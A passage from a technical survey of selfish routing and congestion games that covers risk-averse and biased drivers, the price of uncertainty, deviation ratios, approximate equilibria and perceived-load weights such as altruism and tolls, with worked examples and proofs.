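The bounds on the price of risk aversion require all drivers to have the same γ. If they don't, the proof with alternating paths fails, because drivers on the route C, B, D may weigh risk differently from those elsewhere. Lianeas and colleagues left this case open.

In *When Does Diversity of User Preferences Improve Outcomes in Selfish Routing?*, Cole, Lianeas and Nikolova (2017) asked whether drivers fare better when their attitudes to risk differ than when everyone has the average attitude. They measured cost as each driver perceives it, including the driver's own penalty for risk.

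In the two-road example, drivers with γ = 0.1 all take the certain road and need 30 minutes. Suppose instead that half have γ = 0 and half have γ = 0.2, which keeps the average at 0.1. The cautious half takes the certain road, and the others divide between the two roads until each road takes 20 minutes on average. Everyone then has a perceived cost of 20.

Cole and colleagues proved that diversity never raises the total perceived cost on series-parallel networks, whatever the traffic and the travel-time functions. On these networks, the uniform population uses at least one route where every road has at least as much traffic as it would with the mixed population. No driver in the mixed population would gain by switching to this route, so the average perceived cost in the mixed equilibrium is at most the route's perceived cost averaged over all drivers. That average equals the cost a driver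 with the average attitude would perceive on the route, which is no higher than in the uniform equilibrium because the route's roads carry no more traffic.

On any other network, some travel times make diversity harmful. In the Braess network, for example, suppose each congestible road takes 20x minutes and each of the other two main roads takes exactly 20. The link from north to south is a drawbridge that causes no delay on 25 days out of 26 but takes 52 minutes on the remaining day. Its travel time has a mean of 2 minutes and a variance of 100.

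If everyone has γ = 0.1, the bridge counts as 12 minutes and nobody uses it. Half the drivers go north, half go south, and all need 30 minutes. If half have γ = 0 and half have γ = 0.2, the risk-neutral drivers all cross the bridge and so use both congestible roads. Each of those roads then carries three quarters of the traffic and takes 15 minutes. The risk-neutral drivers need 32 minutes on average and the cautious ones 35, so both groups are worse off than when everyone has γ = 0.1.

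With several origins and destinations, the condition is stricter. Each origin-destination pair must have its own series-parallel network, and any two of these networks that overlap must share complete blocks. A block is a single road or a set of parallel alternatives between two points that all of a pair's drivers must pass. The drivers' average attitude must also be the same for every pair.

The result depends on counting perceived cost. Cole and colleagues note that diversity can increase total travel time even on parallel roads. On Pigou's two roads, if all 100 drivers count each minute on the congestible road as two, their travel times add up to 7,500 minutes, the optimal total. If 80 drivers instead count each of those minutes as one and 20 count it as six, the average is still two, but the 80 take the congestible road and the total rises to 8,400 minutes. The total perceived cost, however,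 falls from 10,000 to 8,400.

### Whose cost should the planner count?

The price of risk aversion is based only on expected travel time, as if the planner were risk-neutral. Nikolova and Stier-Moses justify this by arguing that the planner takes a long view, in which good and bad days average out and total emissions depend on average travel times. Comparing populations with different values of γ also requires a single measure for all of them.

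The objection is that drivers value reliability. Suppose the variable road from the two-road example, which takes 20 minutes on average but counts as 30 to risk-averse drivers, competes with a road that always takes 29, whatever the traffic. Risk-averse drivers choose the certain road, so the ratio of expected times is 1.45, a loss of 45 percent by this measure. But no driver slows down any other, and they all get the road they prefer, willingly accepting 9 extra minutes on average in exchange for reliability.

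In the other examples, part of the loss remains when the planner judges trips by the drivers' own standard. On the Braess network with γκ = 0.5, risk-averse drivers end up with a trip that always takes 40 minutes. If they had all chosen routes as risk-neutral drivers do, they would have had a trip they consider as bad as a certain 30 minutes. By their own standard, the loss is a factor of 1.33 instead of 2, and they inflict it on each other through congestion.

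The 2011 paper compared equilibrium with optimum using the drivers' own costs. By this measure, when standard deviations do not depend on traffic, the price of anarchy is the same as it would be without uncertainty, for example 4/3 for affine mean times. A planner who cares about fuel and emissions has reason to use expected time instead, but there is a strong case for including the value of reliability when assessing how well the roads serve their users.

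## Players who misjudge costs by a bounded amount, 2009 to 2026

A driver who weighs mean travel time against variance has to know both. Many drivers know less, perhaps only that the traffic report is usually accurate to within 10%. Several models therefore leave out probabilities and assume only that players misjudge a cost, or the traffic that determines it, by at most a fixed factor. Such errors barely change the outcome in some games, but in others even tiny errors can make it much worse.

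### Errors that add up from move to move

In *The Price of Uncertainty* (2009), Balcan, Blum and Mansour asked whether small errors can lead players from a good outcome to a much worse one. In their model, an adversary picks which player moves next and, before each move, multiplies or divides the cost of each resource by up to 1 + ε. This change can represent an error in the player's estimate or a real change in the cost, as when rain slows a road for a day. The price of uncertainty is the largest possible ratio of the social cost at a later time to the initial social cost.

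If players' cost estimates may be wrong by a factor of 1 + ε, one move multiplies the potential by at most (1 + ε)². A player who moves believes that the new strategy costs no more than the old one. Both estimates may be wrong, so the true new cost is at most (1 + ε)² times the true old cost. The potential rises by the difference between these two costs, and it already included the old cost, so it grows by at most the same factor. With errors of 1 percent, a hundred moves could multiply the potential by 7.3, and players who make errors may never stop moving.

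Balcan and colleagues bounded how much the potential can grow, however long play continues, in a game where n users each choose one of m facilities and the users of a facility split its fixed price. The bound can be shown with a stack of chips at each facility, one chip per user. The k-th chip from the bottom is worth the price divided by k, so the chips' total value is the potential. When a user moves, the top chip of the old stack goes to the top of the new one, and its value rises by a factor of at most (1 + ε)². A chip can be in only mn places, and its value depends only on its place. Moves that return a chip to an earlier place therefore have no net effect on its value and can be ignored, so its value never exceeds (1 + ε)^(2mn) times the original.

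The bottom chip of each facility in use is worth the facility's full price, so the social cost is never more than the total value of the chips. With 10 facilities and 100 users, errors of 0.1 percent multiply that value by at most 7.4. With errors of 1 percent, the bound on this factor is over 400 million, which is too large to be useful in practice.

The argument fails when a strategy consists of several resources, because a player then compares totals and may accept a much worse resource along with a slightly better one. For example, suppose a single driver's trip has 30 stages, numbered 0 to 29. At stage i, the driver can take a one-minute road or a detour of 1 + 2^i·ε minutes. If we write 1 for each detour and 0 for each short road, the route becomes a binary number b, and the trip takes 30 + bε minutes.

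Going from b to b + 1 adds ε minutes. To make the driver switch, the adversary raises the apparent travel time of one road that is on the old route but not the new one. That road takes at least a minute, so overstating its time by a factor of 1 + ε makes the old route seem at least ε minutes longer. The adversary can repeat this until the driver takes every detour. With errors of 0.001 percent, the trip grows from 30 minutes to more than seven days.

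This takes about a billion moves, and it requires a driver who accepts any route that seems better. A driver who always took the route that seemed best would never need more than (1 + ε)² times the shortest possible time. Balcan and colleagues found the same contrast in several games with n players and m resources:

| Game | Moves | Growth in social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose one facility and split its price | Any that seem better | At most about (1 + ε)^(2mn)·log n |
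| Users choose routes and split the price of each link, with at least m users per origin and destination | Best responses | At most e^((1+ε)²), or 3.4 at ε = 0.1 |
| The same game | Any that seem better | Can be exponential in m |
| Jobs choose among identical servers | Any that seem better | At most 2(1 + ε) |
| Jobs choose between two servers that suit different jobs | Best responses | Can be exponential in n if ε > 2/n |

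In the two server games, the social cost is the load on the busiest server.

Affine congestion games withstand errors well if players make best responses and chance decides who moves next. Let Δ be the total that the players could save if each of them, alone, switched to a best response. The smoothness inequality behind the 5/2 bound gives

C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(s*) + (3/2)Δ.

When the social cost is more than five times the optimum, Δ is therefore at least a third of the social cost. A randomly chosen player who makes a best response lowers the potential by Δ/n on average, and small errors cannot cancel a decrease this large. For errors of up to about 3 percent, the results of Balcan and colleagues imply that the expected social cost never exceeds 25 times the optimum or twice the starting cost, whichever is larger.

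### Drivers who know the traffic only to within a factor

*Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty* (2015) studies a nonatomic game in which drivers are uncertain about the amount of traffic, and this uncertainty does not accumulate. When the load on a road is x, a driver believes it could be anything from x/r to rx, for some r ≥ 1. A larger r can mean that the driver knows less or is more cautious.

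A driver who plans for the worst case assumes a load of rx on every road, and so perceives an affine cost ax + b as arx + b. If all drivers have the same r, they play an ordinary nonatomic game with steeper costs.

At r = 2, this caution leads drivers to the optimum. A road with load x contributes x(ax + b) = ax² + bx to the social cost. A little more traffic raises this at a rate of 2ax + b, which consists of the new driver's own cost, ax + b, and the delay to everyone already there, ax. Economists call this rate the marginal social cost, and a driver with r = 2 perceives exactly this amount. The potential of the perceived game is then

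∫(2at + b)dt from 0 to x = ax² + bx, summed over all roads,

which is the social cost. Every equilibrium of a nonatomic game minimizes its potential, so the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 at r = 1 to 1 at r = 2. A planner could achieve the same by charging each driver a toll equal to the delay they cause.

Beyond r = 2, drivers avoid congestible roads too much. The 2015 paper left a gap between its upper bounds and its examples, which Meir and Parkes later closed with a form of smoothness that uses both the true cost c and the perceived cost ĉ:

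x·c(x) + (y − x)·ĉ(x) ≤ λ·y·c(y) + μ·x·c(x).

The price of anarchy is again at most λ/(1 − μ), because the sum of (y − x)ĉ(x) over all roads is non-negative when x is an equilibrium of the perceived game.

For the perceived cost arx + b with r ≤ 2, we can take λ = 1 and μ = (1 − r/2)². On the terms with a, the right side then exceeds the left by (y − rx/2)², which is never negative. For r ≥ 2, the inequality holds with λ = r²/(4(r − 1)) and μ = 0. The resulting bounds are

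4/(4r − r²) for 1 ≤ r ≤ 2, and r²/(4(r − 1)) for r ≥ 2.

| r | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.78 |

By this measure, drivers who overestimate traffic do more harm than drivers with perfect information only if they overestimate it by a factor of more than four. Pigou's two-road network attains each of these values. For r = 4, suppose 90 cars choose between a road that takes x minutes when x cars use it and a road that always takes 240 minutes. Drivers count the first road as 4x minutes, so only 60 take it, and the total travel time is 60 × 60 + 30 × 240 = 10,800 minutes. If everyone took the first road, the total would be 8,100 minutes.

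The optimal value r = 2 is specific to affine costs. For a cost proportional to x², the marginal social cost is three times the cost, and a driver with r = √3, or about 1.73, perceives this marginal cost. Caution can still help at other values of r. Meir and Parkes give a Braess network in which the congestible roads take x², the other two main roads take 1 and the link is free. Drivers who know the traffic all use the link and take 1.63 times the optimal time, while drivers with r = 3 avoid the link and take 1.016 times as long as the optimum.

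Real uncertainty about traffic need not grow in proportion to the load. If many drivers decide independently, their total varies little in relative terms, so r should be close to 1. The 2015 paper defends the assumption of proportional uncertainty by citing experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, in which people judged the uncertainty of a quantity as if it were proportional to its size. An interval around the usual load also cannot represent a road that is normally clear but occasionally blocked by an accident.

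### Minimizing regret instead of cost

Drivers may instead minimize their worst-case regret, where regret is the extra time their road takes compared with the best road. Suppose two parallel roads take 5 + x and 2 + x minutes at load x, their loads are 3 and 5, and r = 2. In the worst case, the first road takes 11 minutes and the second takes 12, so a driver who minimizes worst-case cost takes the first. The worst-case regret is 11 − 4.5 = 6.5 minutes on the first road and 12 − 6.5 = 5.5 minutes on the second, so a driver who minimizes worst-case regret takes the second.

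With only two roads, e and f, there is a simple relation between the rules. Let their loads be x and z. A driver who minimizes regret prefers e when

c_e(rx) + c_e(x/r) < c_f(rz) + c_f(z/r).

For affine costs, a driver who minimizes regret makes the same choices as a worst-case driver with (r + 1/r)/2 in place of r, so minimizing regret is the milder form of caution. It leads to the optimum at r = 2 + √3 (about 3.73). At r = 10, the worst ratio on Pigou's roads is 1.57, compared with 2.78 for worst-case drivers.

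With three or more roads, regret also depends on roads the driver does not use, and the game is generally no longer a congestion game. The 2015 paper proves a weaker result for parallel roads whose costs satisfy a mild convexity condition. From any outcome, some sequence of improving moves leads to an equilibrium, though other sequences may cycle. The paper gives no bound on the price of anarchy for larger networks.

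### Drivers with different biases

Drivers may also differ in r. When they minimize worst-case cost, an equilibrium still exists, but drivers who keep switching to roads with lower worst-case cost can cycle forever, even on three parallel roads. The published version of the 2015 paper also bounded the social cost of mixed populations in all affine networks. Brown and Marden found a counterexample, and the corrected version restricts the result to parallel roads.

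Meir and Parkes then studied mixed populations more generally. Each type of driver has its own perceived cost functions, whatever the reason, and the planner counts the true costs. The biased price of anarchy is the largest ratio of the true social cost at an equilibrium of the perceived game to the minimum true social cost. The values in the table for r are biased prices of anarchy for populations in which everyone has the same bias.

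How much drivers can suffer because others judge costs differently depends on a number k, which Meir and Parkes call the serial-parallel width of the network. A cut is a set of roads that contains at least one road from every route, and it is minimal if removing any road would stop it from being a cut. The width is the largest number of roads that a single route shares with a minimal cut. It is 1 for series-parallel networks and 2 for the Braess network, where the route across the link uses both congestible roads.

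Meir and Parkes proved that drivers of a given type never perceive a higher cost than they would if everyone were of their type and there were k times as much traffic. We can show this by comparing the mixed equilibrium, with total traffic 1, to an equilibrium of this imaginary population, with total traffic k. Suppose drivers of the given type perceive a higher cost in the mixed equilibrium. Then every route used by the imaginary population contains a road with more traffic in the mixed equilibrium. These roads block all the routes in use, so we can choose a minimal cut from them. The cut carries at least k units in the imaginary equilibrium and therefore more than k in the mixed one. But the mixed population has only one unit, so some driver crosses more than k roads of the cut, which contradicts the definition of k.

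On a series-parallel network with affine travel times, drivers who judge costs correctly take on average at most 4/3 of the optimal average time, even if all the other drivers act maliciously. On the Braess network, the bound is 8/3.

For drivers with a common origin and destination, Meir and Parkes also bounded the total cost in terms of the average bias. If true and perceived costs are affine, the biased price of anarchy is at most 16k/3 times the average of the drivers' individual bounds. Suppose 99 percent of drivers on a series-parallel network, where k = 1, know the traffic and 1 percent have r = 100. The individual bounds are 1.33 and 25.3, with an average of 1.57, so the biased price of anarchy is at most 8.4. The factor of 16/3 makes the guarantee loose, but it shows that a small group with an extreme bias can do only limited harm on such a network.

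### The deviation ratio

In *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games*, Kleer and Schäfer (2016) compared the equilibrium under perceived travel times with the equilibrium under true travel times, rather than with the optimum. Drivers perceive a travel time ℓ as ℓ + δ, where the deviation δ lies between αℓ and βℓ, with −1 < α ≤ 0 ≤ β. The deviation ratio is the largest possible ratio of the true social cost of the first equilibrium to that of the second.

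Risk aversion is the special case in which δ is the penalty γv of mean-variance drivers, which is at most γκ·ℓ. Lianeas and colleagues had assumed this limit only at the equilibrium loads, whereas the deviation ratio requires it at all loads. Their weaker assumption is enough because we can change v at other loads and the same outcome remains an equilibrium. For example, if v = 0.3ℓ on some road at equilibrium, we can replace v with 0.3ℓ at every load. The price of risk aversion is therefore at most the deviation ratio for α = 0 and β = γκ.

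For a network with n junctions, one origin and one destination, the deviation ratio is at most

1 + [(β − α)/(1 + α)]·(n − 1)/2, with (n − 1)/2 rounded up.

The proof again uses alternating paths. The fraction appears because drivers' choices do not change when we divide all perceived times by 1 + α. Perceived times then lie between ℓ and ℓ(1 + β)/(1 + α), as if drivers only overestimated travel times. Kleer and Schäfer gave matching examples for every n, whereas the nested Braess networks matched the bound only at powers of 2.

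Negative deviations also cover drivers who seek risk. If γκ = −0.5, these drivers treat a road with variable travel times as taking as little as half its mean time. The bound for a network with four junctions is then 3, compared with 2 for risk-averse drivers with γκ = 0.5.

Small errors can greatly increase the social cost in large networks. If drivers misjudge each road's travel time by up to 1 percent in either direction, the fraction is 0.02/0.99, and the social cost can double in a network with 100 junctions. This requires travel times that rise abruptly at particular loads. Finding the most harmful deviations for a given network is NP-hard, even with linear travel times, so a planner cannot easily check how much such errors could increase travel costs in a particular city.

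For affine travel times and α = 0, Kleer and Schäfer found that the ratio of the perceived equilibrium to the optimum is at most (1 + β)²/(3/4 + β) in networks of any size. At β = 0.5, this improves the earlier bound of 2 to 1.8. The two-road example from the study of risk aversion attains this value, so it is exact.

The paper also gives a bound for drivers who measure risk by the standard deviation. For affine travel times, the bound is 4(1 + β)/(3 − β), where β = γκ < 3, which gives 2.4 at β = 0.5. This partly answers a question that the 2018 journal article on risk-averse routing still listed as open. A preliminary result for series-parallel networks shows that the ratio is at most 1 + γκ when drivers have different attitudes to risk, where γ is now the drivers' average.

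### Drivers who tolerate slightly slower routes

If perceived travel times lie between (1 + α)ℓ and (1 + β)ℓ, where ℓ is the true time, every driver uses a route that takes at most (1 + β)/(1 + α) times as long as the fastest. The outcome is therefore an approximate equilibrium, whatever causes the errors. Drivers may also knowingly choose a slower route, out of habit or because a navigation app recommends it.

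In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) asked how far the total travel time can differ from its value at an exact equilibrium when every driver uses a route that takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest one available.

Their first example is a chain of ten Pigou networks. At each stage, drivers choose between a road that takes 10x minutes when a share x of the traffic uses it and a road that always takes 10 minutes. In equilibrium everyone takes the road that slows with traffic at every stage, and the trip lasts 100 minutes.

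Now suppose an app divides the drivers into ten equal groups and asks each group to take the constant road at a different stage. Every congestible road then carries nine tenths of the traffic and takes 9 minutes. Each driver takes nine of these roads and one constant road, so the trip lasts 9 × 9 + 10 = 91 minutes, 9 percent less than in the equilibrium. A driver who ignored the app and took the fastest route, which uses only congestible roads, would need 90 minutes and so save only one more minute.

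The example works because the tolerance applies to the whole trip. At one stage, a driver accepts a road that is 11 percent slower, but this lengthens the trip by only 1.1 percent, and the driver benefits at the other nine stages, where other drivers take the slower road. On a single Pigou network, a tolerance of 1.1 percent could reduce the total by only about 1.1 percent.

Tolerance can also make traffic worse. Suppose that in a Braess network each congestible road takes 20x minutes when a fraction x of the drivers use it, each constant road takes 10 minutes, and the link takes no time. In one equilibrium, half the drivers go north, half go south, and everyone needs 20 minutes. If all of them use the link, they need 40 minutes, and a driver who switched to one of the original routes would need 30. Drivers who tolerate routes a third slower than the fastest can therefore remain in an outcome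 that takes twice as long as the equilibrium.

For polynomial travel times of degree d with non-negative coefficients, Cheng and Jiang found the exact limits in both directions. For small ε, the total can fall or rise by a share of about √(dε), whatever the size of the network. On a series-parallel network of depth h, meaning that no route has more than h roads, it can fall by about hε at most and rise by at most ε. The bound on the rise comes from earlier work by Kleer and Schäfer. For affine travel times, the exact formulas give:

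| Tolerance ε | Largest fall, any network | Largest rise, any network | Largest fall, series-parallel, depth 3 | Largest rise, series-parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1% |
| 5% | 16.0% | 27.9% | 11.3% | 5% |
| 10% | 19.7% | 43.2% | 17.8% | 10% |

The fall cannot exceed 25 percent for affine travel times, because the equilibrium takes at most 4/3 of the optimal time. Bounds derived from the price of anarchy allow a change of 25 to 33 percent even when ε is close to 0, so the new bounds matter most for small tolerances. They also limit the harm from misjudgment. Drivers who misjudge each road's travel time by up to 1 percent either way use routes at most 2.02 percent slower than the fastest, so with affine travel times the total travel time rises by at most 16 percent, even in a network with 100 junctions.

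An early version of the paper, from February 2026, gave changes of order √(dε) but not the exact limits. Cheng and Jiang then used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help sharpen the bounds and simplify the proofs.

### Where the square root comes from

The proof for the fall splits the change into two steps. Let x be the loads at the exact equilibrium and y the loads at the approximate one. First keep all drivers on their old routes but give each road the travel time it has at the loads y. This saves

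T = Σ x[c(x) − c(y)], summed over all roads.

Then move the drivers to their new routes at these travel times, which costs an extra

R = Σ (y − x)c(y).

The total falls by T − R. In the chain of ten networks, T is 10 minutes per driver because the old route now takes 90 minutes instead of 100. R is 1 minute.

The tolerance limits R from above. No driver's new route takes more than 1 + ε times as long as their old one would, so R is at most ε times the cost of the old routes at the new times:

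R ≤ ε[C(x) − T].

The exact equilibrium limits R from below. At the old travel times, the new routes cannot be cheaper in total than the old ones, so R is at least Σ (y − x)[c(y) − c(x)]. For affine costs, this sum is Σ a(x − y)², while T is Σ ax(x − y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

T² ≤ Σ ax² · Σ a(x − y)² ≤ C(x)·R.

Let t = T/C(x) be the relative saving in the first step. Combining the two limits on R gives t² ≤ ε(1 − t), so t is at most about √ε. The second step uses up at least t² of this saving, so the net fall is at most t − t². In the chain, t is 0.1 and ε is 1/90, so both sides of the inequality equal 0.01. The net fall is 0.1 − 0.01, or 9 percent, and no network with affine travel times can have a larger one at this tolerance.

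For degree d, Cheng and Jiang replace t² with t[1 − (1 − t)^(1/d)], which is close to t²/d when t is small. This turns √ε into √(dε). They prove the bound on the rise with the dual of an optimization problem that looks for the smallest R at a given increase in social cost. For affine costs and ε ≤ 1/3, the result is

C(y) ≤ C(x)/[1 − √(ε/(1 + ε))].

At ε = 1/3, the right side is 2C(x), the value in the Braess example.

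On series-parallel networks, the first step can save less. Cheng and Jiang show by induction on the structure of the network that every route takes at least 1/(1 + hε) of the equilibrium time at the new travel times. T is therefore at most hε/(1 + hε) times C(x). The rise is bounded because, whatever the new distribution of traffic, some route takes no longer than at the exact equilibrium, a property that also appears in the work on risk aversion. Drivers who tolerate a factor of 1 + ε therefore take at most 1 + ε times the equilibrium time.

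The layout of the network matters as well as the length of its routes. Cheng and Jiang built a larger variant of the Braess network with 20 junctions, in which no route has more than three roads. At a tolerance of 1.1 percent, its total travel time can fall by 9 percent, as in the chain. With different travel times on the same roads, the total can rise by 11 percent at a tolerance of 1 percent.

The two kinds of network differ even more when travel times can be any functions that do not fall with load. Even a tiny tolerance can then remove almost all of the travel time on suitable Braess-type networks, but at least a share 1/(1 + hε) remains on a series-parallel network of depth h.

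## One formula for many attitudes: perceived load, 2017

The proofs of the bounds 5/2 for the ordinary game, 5/3 for risk-neutral players served in random order and 2 for pessimists differ only in their coefficients. Kleer and Schäfer replaced them with a single calculation for affine costs. It also covers altruistic players and players who pay tolls, and it gives the weight players should put on congestion to make the worst equilibrium as good as possible.

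### Two weights

If x players use a resource with cost function ax + b, each of them perceives the load as 1 + ρ(x − 1). A player counts themselves fully and each of the other x − 1 users with weight ρ ≥ 0, so the perceived cost is

a[1 + ρ(x − 1)] + b.

The planner does the same with a weight σ, so the resource adds x(a[1 + σ(x − 1)] + b) to the social cost. All players have the same ρ.

Setting ρ = σ = 1 gives the ordinary congestion game. In the random-order game, the average cost on a resource is a(x + 1)/2 + b = a[1 + (x − 1)/2] + b, so the planner's weight σ is 1/2. The players' weight ρ is 1/2 if they are risk-neutral, 1 if they consider only the worst case, and 3/4 if they give equal weight to the average and the worst case.

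Altruism corresponds to σ = 1 and ρ > 1. The perceived cost is the player's own cost, ax + b, plus (ρ − 1)·a(x − 1). The factor a(x − 1) is the extra cost the player causes the other users, and ρ − 1 is the weight the player gives to it. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, define an altruist's perceived cost as 1 − α times their own cost plus α times the social cost. If α is the same for everyone, this gives the same equilibria as ρ = 1 + α. At ρ = 2, players care only about the social cost, and above 2 they care more about others than about themselves. A player with ρ < 1 is spiteful and treats other people's delay as a benefit.

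A weight below 1 can also represent a toll. Dividing all perceived costs by ρ changes no player's choice, and it turns the perceived cost into

ax + b + [(1 − ρ)/ρ]·(a + b).

The player acts like an ordinary player who pays a fixed toll equal to (1 − ρ)/ρ times the cost of using the resource alone. The planner refunds the toll and leaves it out of the social cost, so σ is still 1.

### The price of anarchy and the inequality behind it

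For σ ≥ 1/2, Kleer and Schäfer proved that the price of anarchy is

- [2ρ(1 + σ) + 1]/(ρ + 1) if σ ≤ ρ ≤ 2σ;
- ρ + 1 if ρ ≥ 2σ.

At ρ = 2σ, both expressions equal 2σ + 1. The first expression gives the known values of 5/2, 5/3 and 2. The value of 2 is for worst-case players, who lie on the boundary between the two ranges. Players who weigh the average and the worst case equally have a price of anarchy of 1.86.

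The proof starts, as before, from the fact that no player gains by switching to their strategy in the optimum. With loads x at the equilibrium s and y at the optimum s*, and costs equal to perceived loads, this gives

Σ { y(1 + ρx) − x[1 + ρ(x − 1)] } ≥ 0, summed over all resources.

It is then enough to find λ > 0 and μ < 1 such that, for all whole numbers x and y,

y(1 + ρx) − x[1 + ρ(x − 1)] ≤ λ·y[1 + σ(y − 1)] − (1 − μ)·x[1 + σ(x − 1)].

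Summed over all resources, this gives 0 ≤ λC(s*) − (1 − μ)C(s), so the ratio is at most λ/(1 − μ). Kleer and Schäfer used

λ = [2ρ(1 + σ) + 1]/(1 + 2σ) and 1 − μ = (1 + ρ)/(1 + 2σ).

In the ordinary game, these are the usual 5/3 and 2/3. They are 5/4 and 3/4 for risk-neutral players in random order, and 2 and 1 for worst-case players, as in the proof that the stretch is 2. Fixed costs also satisfy the inequality, because λ ≥ 1 ≥ 1 − μ.

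To check the inequality, multiply both sides by 1 + 2σ and consider the right side minus the left. For (x, y) = (1, 1) and (2, 1), this difference is zero whatever the values of ρ and σ. For (1, 0), a resource that one player uses at equilibrium and nobody uses in the optimum, it is 2σ − ρ, which is where the condition ρ ≤ 2σ comes from. For every other pair, the difference never falls as ρ rises, so we need only check it at ρ = σ. There, after division by σ, it never falls as σ rises, so we need only check it at σ = 1/2. What remains is

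x² + x − 4xy + 5y² − 3y ≥ 0,

the inequality that proved the bound of 5/3. The case of risk-neutral players in random order thus implies all the others.

Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, explained why the smoothness condition must subtract the players' present perceived costs, which the ordinary condition does not do. Ordinary smoothness assumes that the players' perceived costs add up to at least the social cost, so it does not apply if they add up to less in even one outcome, as can happen when ρ < σ. If they add up to more, the bound is valid but can be far too high. For worst-case players in random order, large loads require λ to be at least 1/μ. The bound λ/(1 − μ) is then at least 1/[μ(1 − μ)], which is never below 4, although the true value is 2.

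Chandan and colleagues call the version with the subtraction generalized smoothness. They proved it gives the exact price of anarchy whenever perceived and social costs on each resource depend only on its load. For any given number of players, a linear program computes the value.

### Games that reach the bound

The three-player game from the 5/2 bound again supplies the worst case. Each g resource costs its load, and each h resource now costs ρ times its load. If everyone plays long, a player has a g resource to themselves and shares each of two h resources with one other player. Their perceived cost is

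1 + 2ρ(1 + ρ) = 1 + 2ρ + 2ρ².

After a switch to the short strategy, the player would be one of two users of a g resource and one of three users of an h resource, with a perceived cost of

(1 + ρ) + ρ(1 + 2ρ) = 1 + 2ρ + 2ρ².

No player gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The planner's cost per player is 1 + 2ρ(1 + σ) in this equilibrium and 1 + ρ if everyone plays short. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula.

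The tie makes this equilibrium fragile. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) analyses the ordinary game, where ρ = 1, with players who randomize and gradually shift towards lower-cost strategies. A player strictly prefers short if either of the other players has any chance of playing it. Such learners therefore move away from the bad equilibrium and never reach it if everyone randomizes at the start.

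For ρ ≥ 2σ, two players are enough to reach a ratio of 1 + ρ. Each player has a resource whose cost equals its load, and can use either that resource or the other player's together with a private resource that costs ρ. If both use their own, each has a cost of 1. If both use the other's, each has a cost of 1 + ρ. The second outcome is an equilibrium because a player who switched back would share a resource and perceive the same cost. Neither outcome puts more than one player on any resource, so σ does not affect the ratio.

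According to the formula, altruism raises the price of anarchy. With σ = 1, it rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for players who care only about the social cost (ρ = 2). In the three-player game with ρ = 2, the total is 27 if everyone plays long and 9 if everyone plays short, but a single player switching from long to short would leave the total at 27. A toll equal to the delay a player causes others has the same effect as this altruism. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) also found a price of anarchy of 3 for such tolls, worse than with no toll. In nonatomic games, the same perceived cost leads drivers to the optimum.

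Altruism does help on some simple networks. Suppose two players can use a resource that costs x or one that costs (1 + ρ)x, where x is the load. Both may stay on the first, where each perceives a cost of 1 + ρ. Their actual costs then total 4, compared with 2 + ρ if they split up. The ratio of these totals falls from 4/3 at ρ = 1 to 1 at ρ = 2. Kleer and Schäfer showed that 4/(2 + ρ) is the exact price of anarchy in this range for linear costs on extension-parallel networks, which consist of parallel routes that may branch again after a shared road. When ρ exceeds 2, players leave shared resources too readily. At ρ = 3, if the second resource costs slightly less than four times its load, one player moves there and the total rises from 4 to almost 5.

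### Why a weight of 0.625 is best

For σ = 1, the formula is (4ρ + 1)/(ρ + 1), which falls as ρ falls. At ρ = 0.625 it gives 2.155, compared with 2.5 in the ordinary game. Giving congestion less weight can help players because it acts like a toll on each resource, which discourages strategies that use many resources. At ρ = 0.625, the toll is (1 − ρ)/ρ = 0.6. In the bad equilibrium of the original three-player game, a player's three resources would then cost 5 + 3 × 0.6 = 6.8, while switching to two would cost 5 + 2 × 0.6 = 6.2, so the bad equilibrium disappears. Other versions of the game still have a bad equilibrium, but their ratio is at most 2.155.

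Below 0.625, a larger version of the same game becomes the worst case. It has 47 players, 47 g resources and 47 h resources, with the resources arranged in two circles. Each player's short strategy uses their own g resource and 10 consecutive h resources. Their long strategy uses the next player's g resource and the other 37 h resources. Each h resource therefore has 37 users if everyone plays long and 10 if everyone plays short.

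When ρ = 0.5 and each h resource costs 1/1016 of its load, a player in the long outcome perceives a cost of 1.692 and would perceive the same cost after switching, so the outcome is an equilibrium. The true cost per player is 2.347 in this equilibrium and 1.098 if everyone plays short, a ratio of 2.14. The formula gives only 2, so it no longer holds at ρ = 0.5.

As the loads on the h resources grow, with about 3.73 users in the long outcome for each user in the short one, the ratio approaches 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.155, for every positive ρ. The formula gives the same value at ρ = 0.626, which Kleer and Schäfer round to 0.625. For larger ρ, the three-player game has a higher ratio than this limit. For smaller ρ, the large game keeps the worst-case ratio from falling below it.

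Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos had already found the value 2.155 in work on tolls. Kleer and Schäfer added that no other ρ gives a lower value. Paccagnan and colleagues proved that no fixed toll gives a lower value if it depends only on the cost function of the resource it applies to. Tolls that vary with the load lower the value to 2.012.

Very small weights are much worse, because players then underestimate crowding. Suppose 101 players share a resource whose cost to each player equals the number of players using it, and each player also has a private resource that always costs 31. With ρ = 0.3, a player on the shared resource perceives a load of 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 31 and has no reason to switch. The total cost is 10,201, although moving 85 players to their private resources would reduce it to 2,891. Kleer and Schäfer used similar games to show that the price of anarchy is at least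 4/[ρ(4 − ρ)] for ρ ≤ 1, which grows without limit as ρ approaches 0.

### The best weight when players are served in random order

Kleer and Schäfer did not give the best weight for σ = 1/2, but it follows from their results. The formula becomes (3ρ + 1)/(ρ + 1), so a smaller ρ again lowers the price of anarchy as long as the formula holds. Its lower limit, h(σ), is the largest value over all t > 1 of

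σ(t² − 1)/[(1 + σ)t² − (2σ + 1)t + 2σ(σ + 1)],

where t stands for the ratio x/y of the two loads on a resource. For σ = 1, the maximum is at t = 2 + √3, or 3.73, and equals 0.626. For σ = 1/2, it is at t = 2.618 and equals 1/√5, or about 0.447. At that weight, the price of anarchy is (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618.

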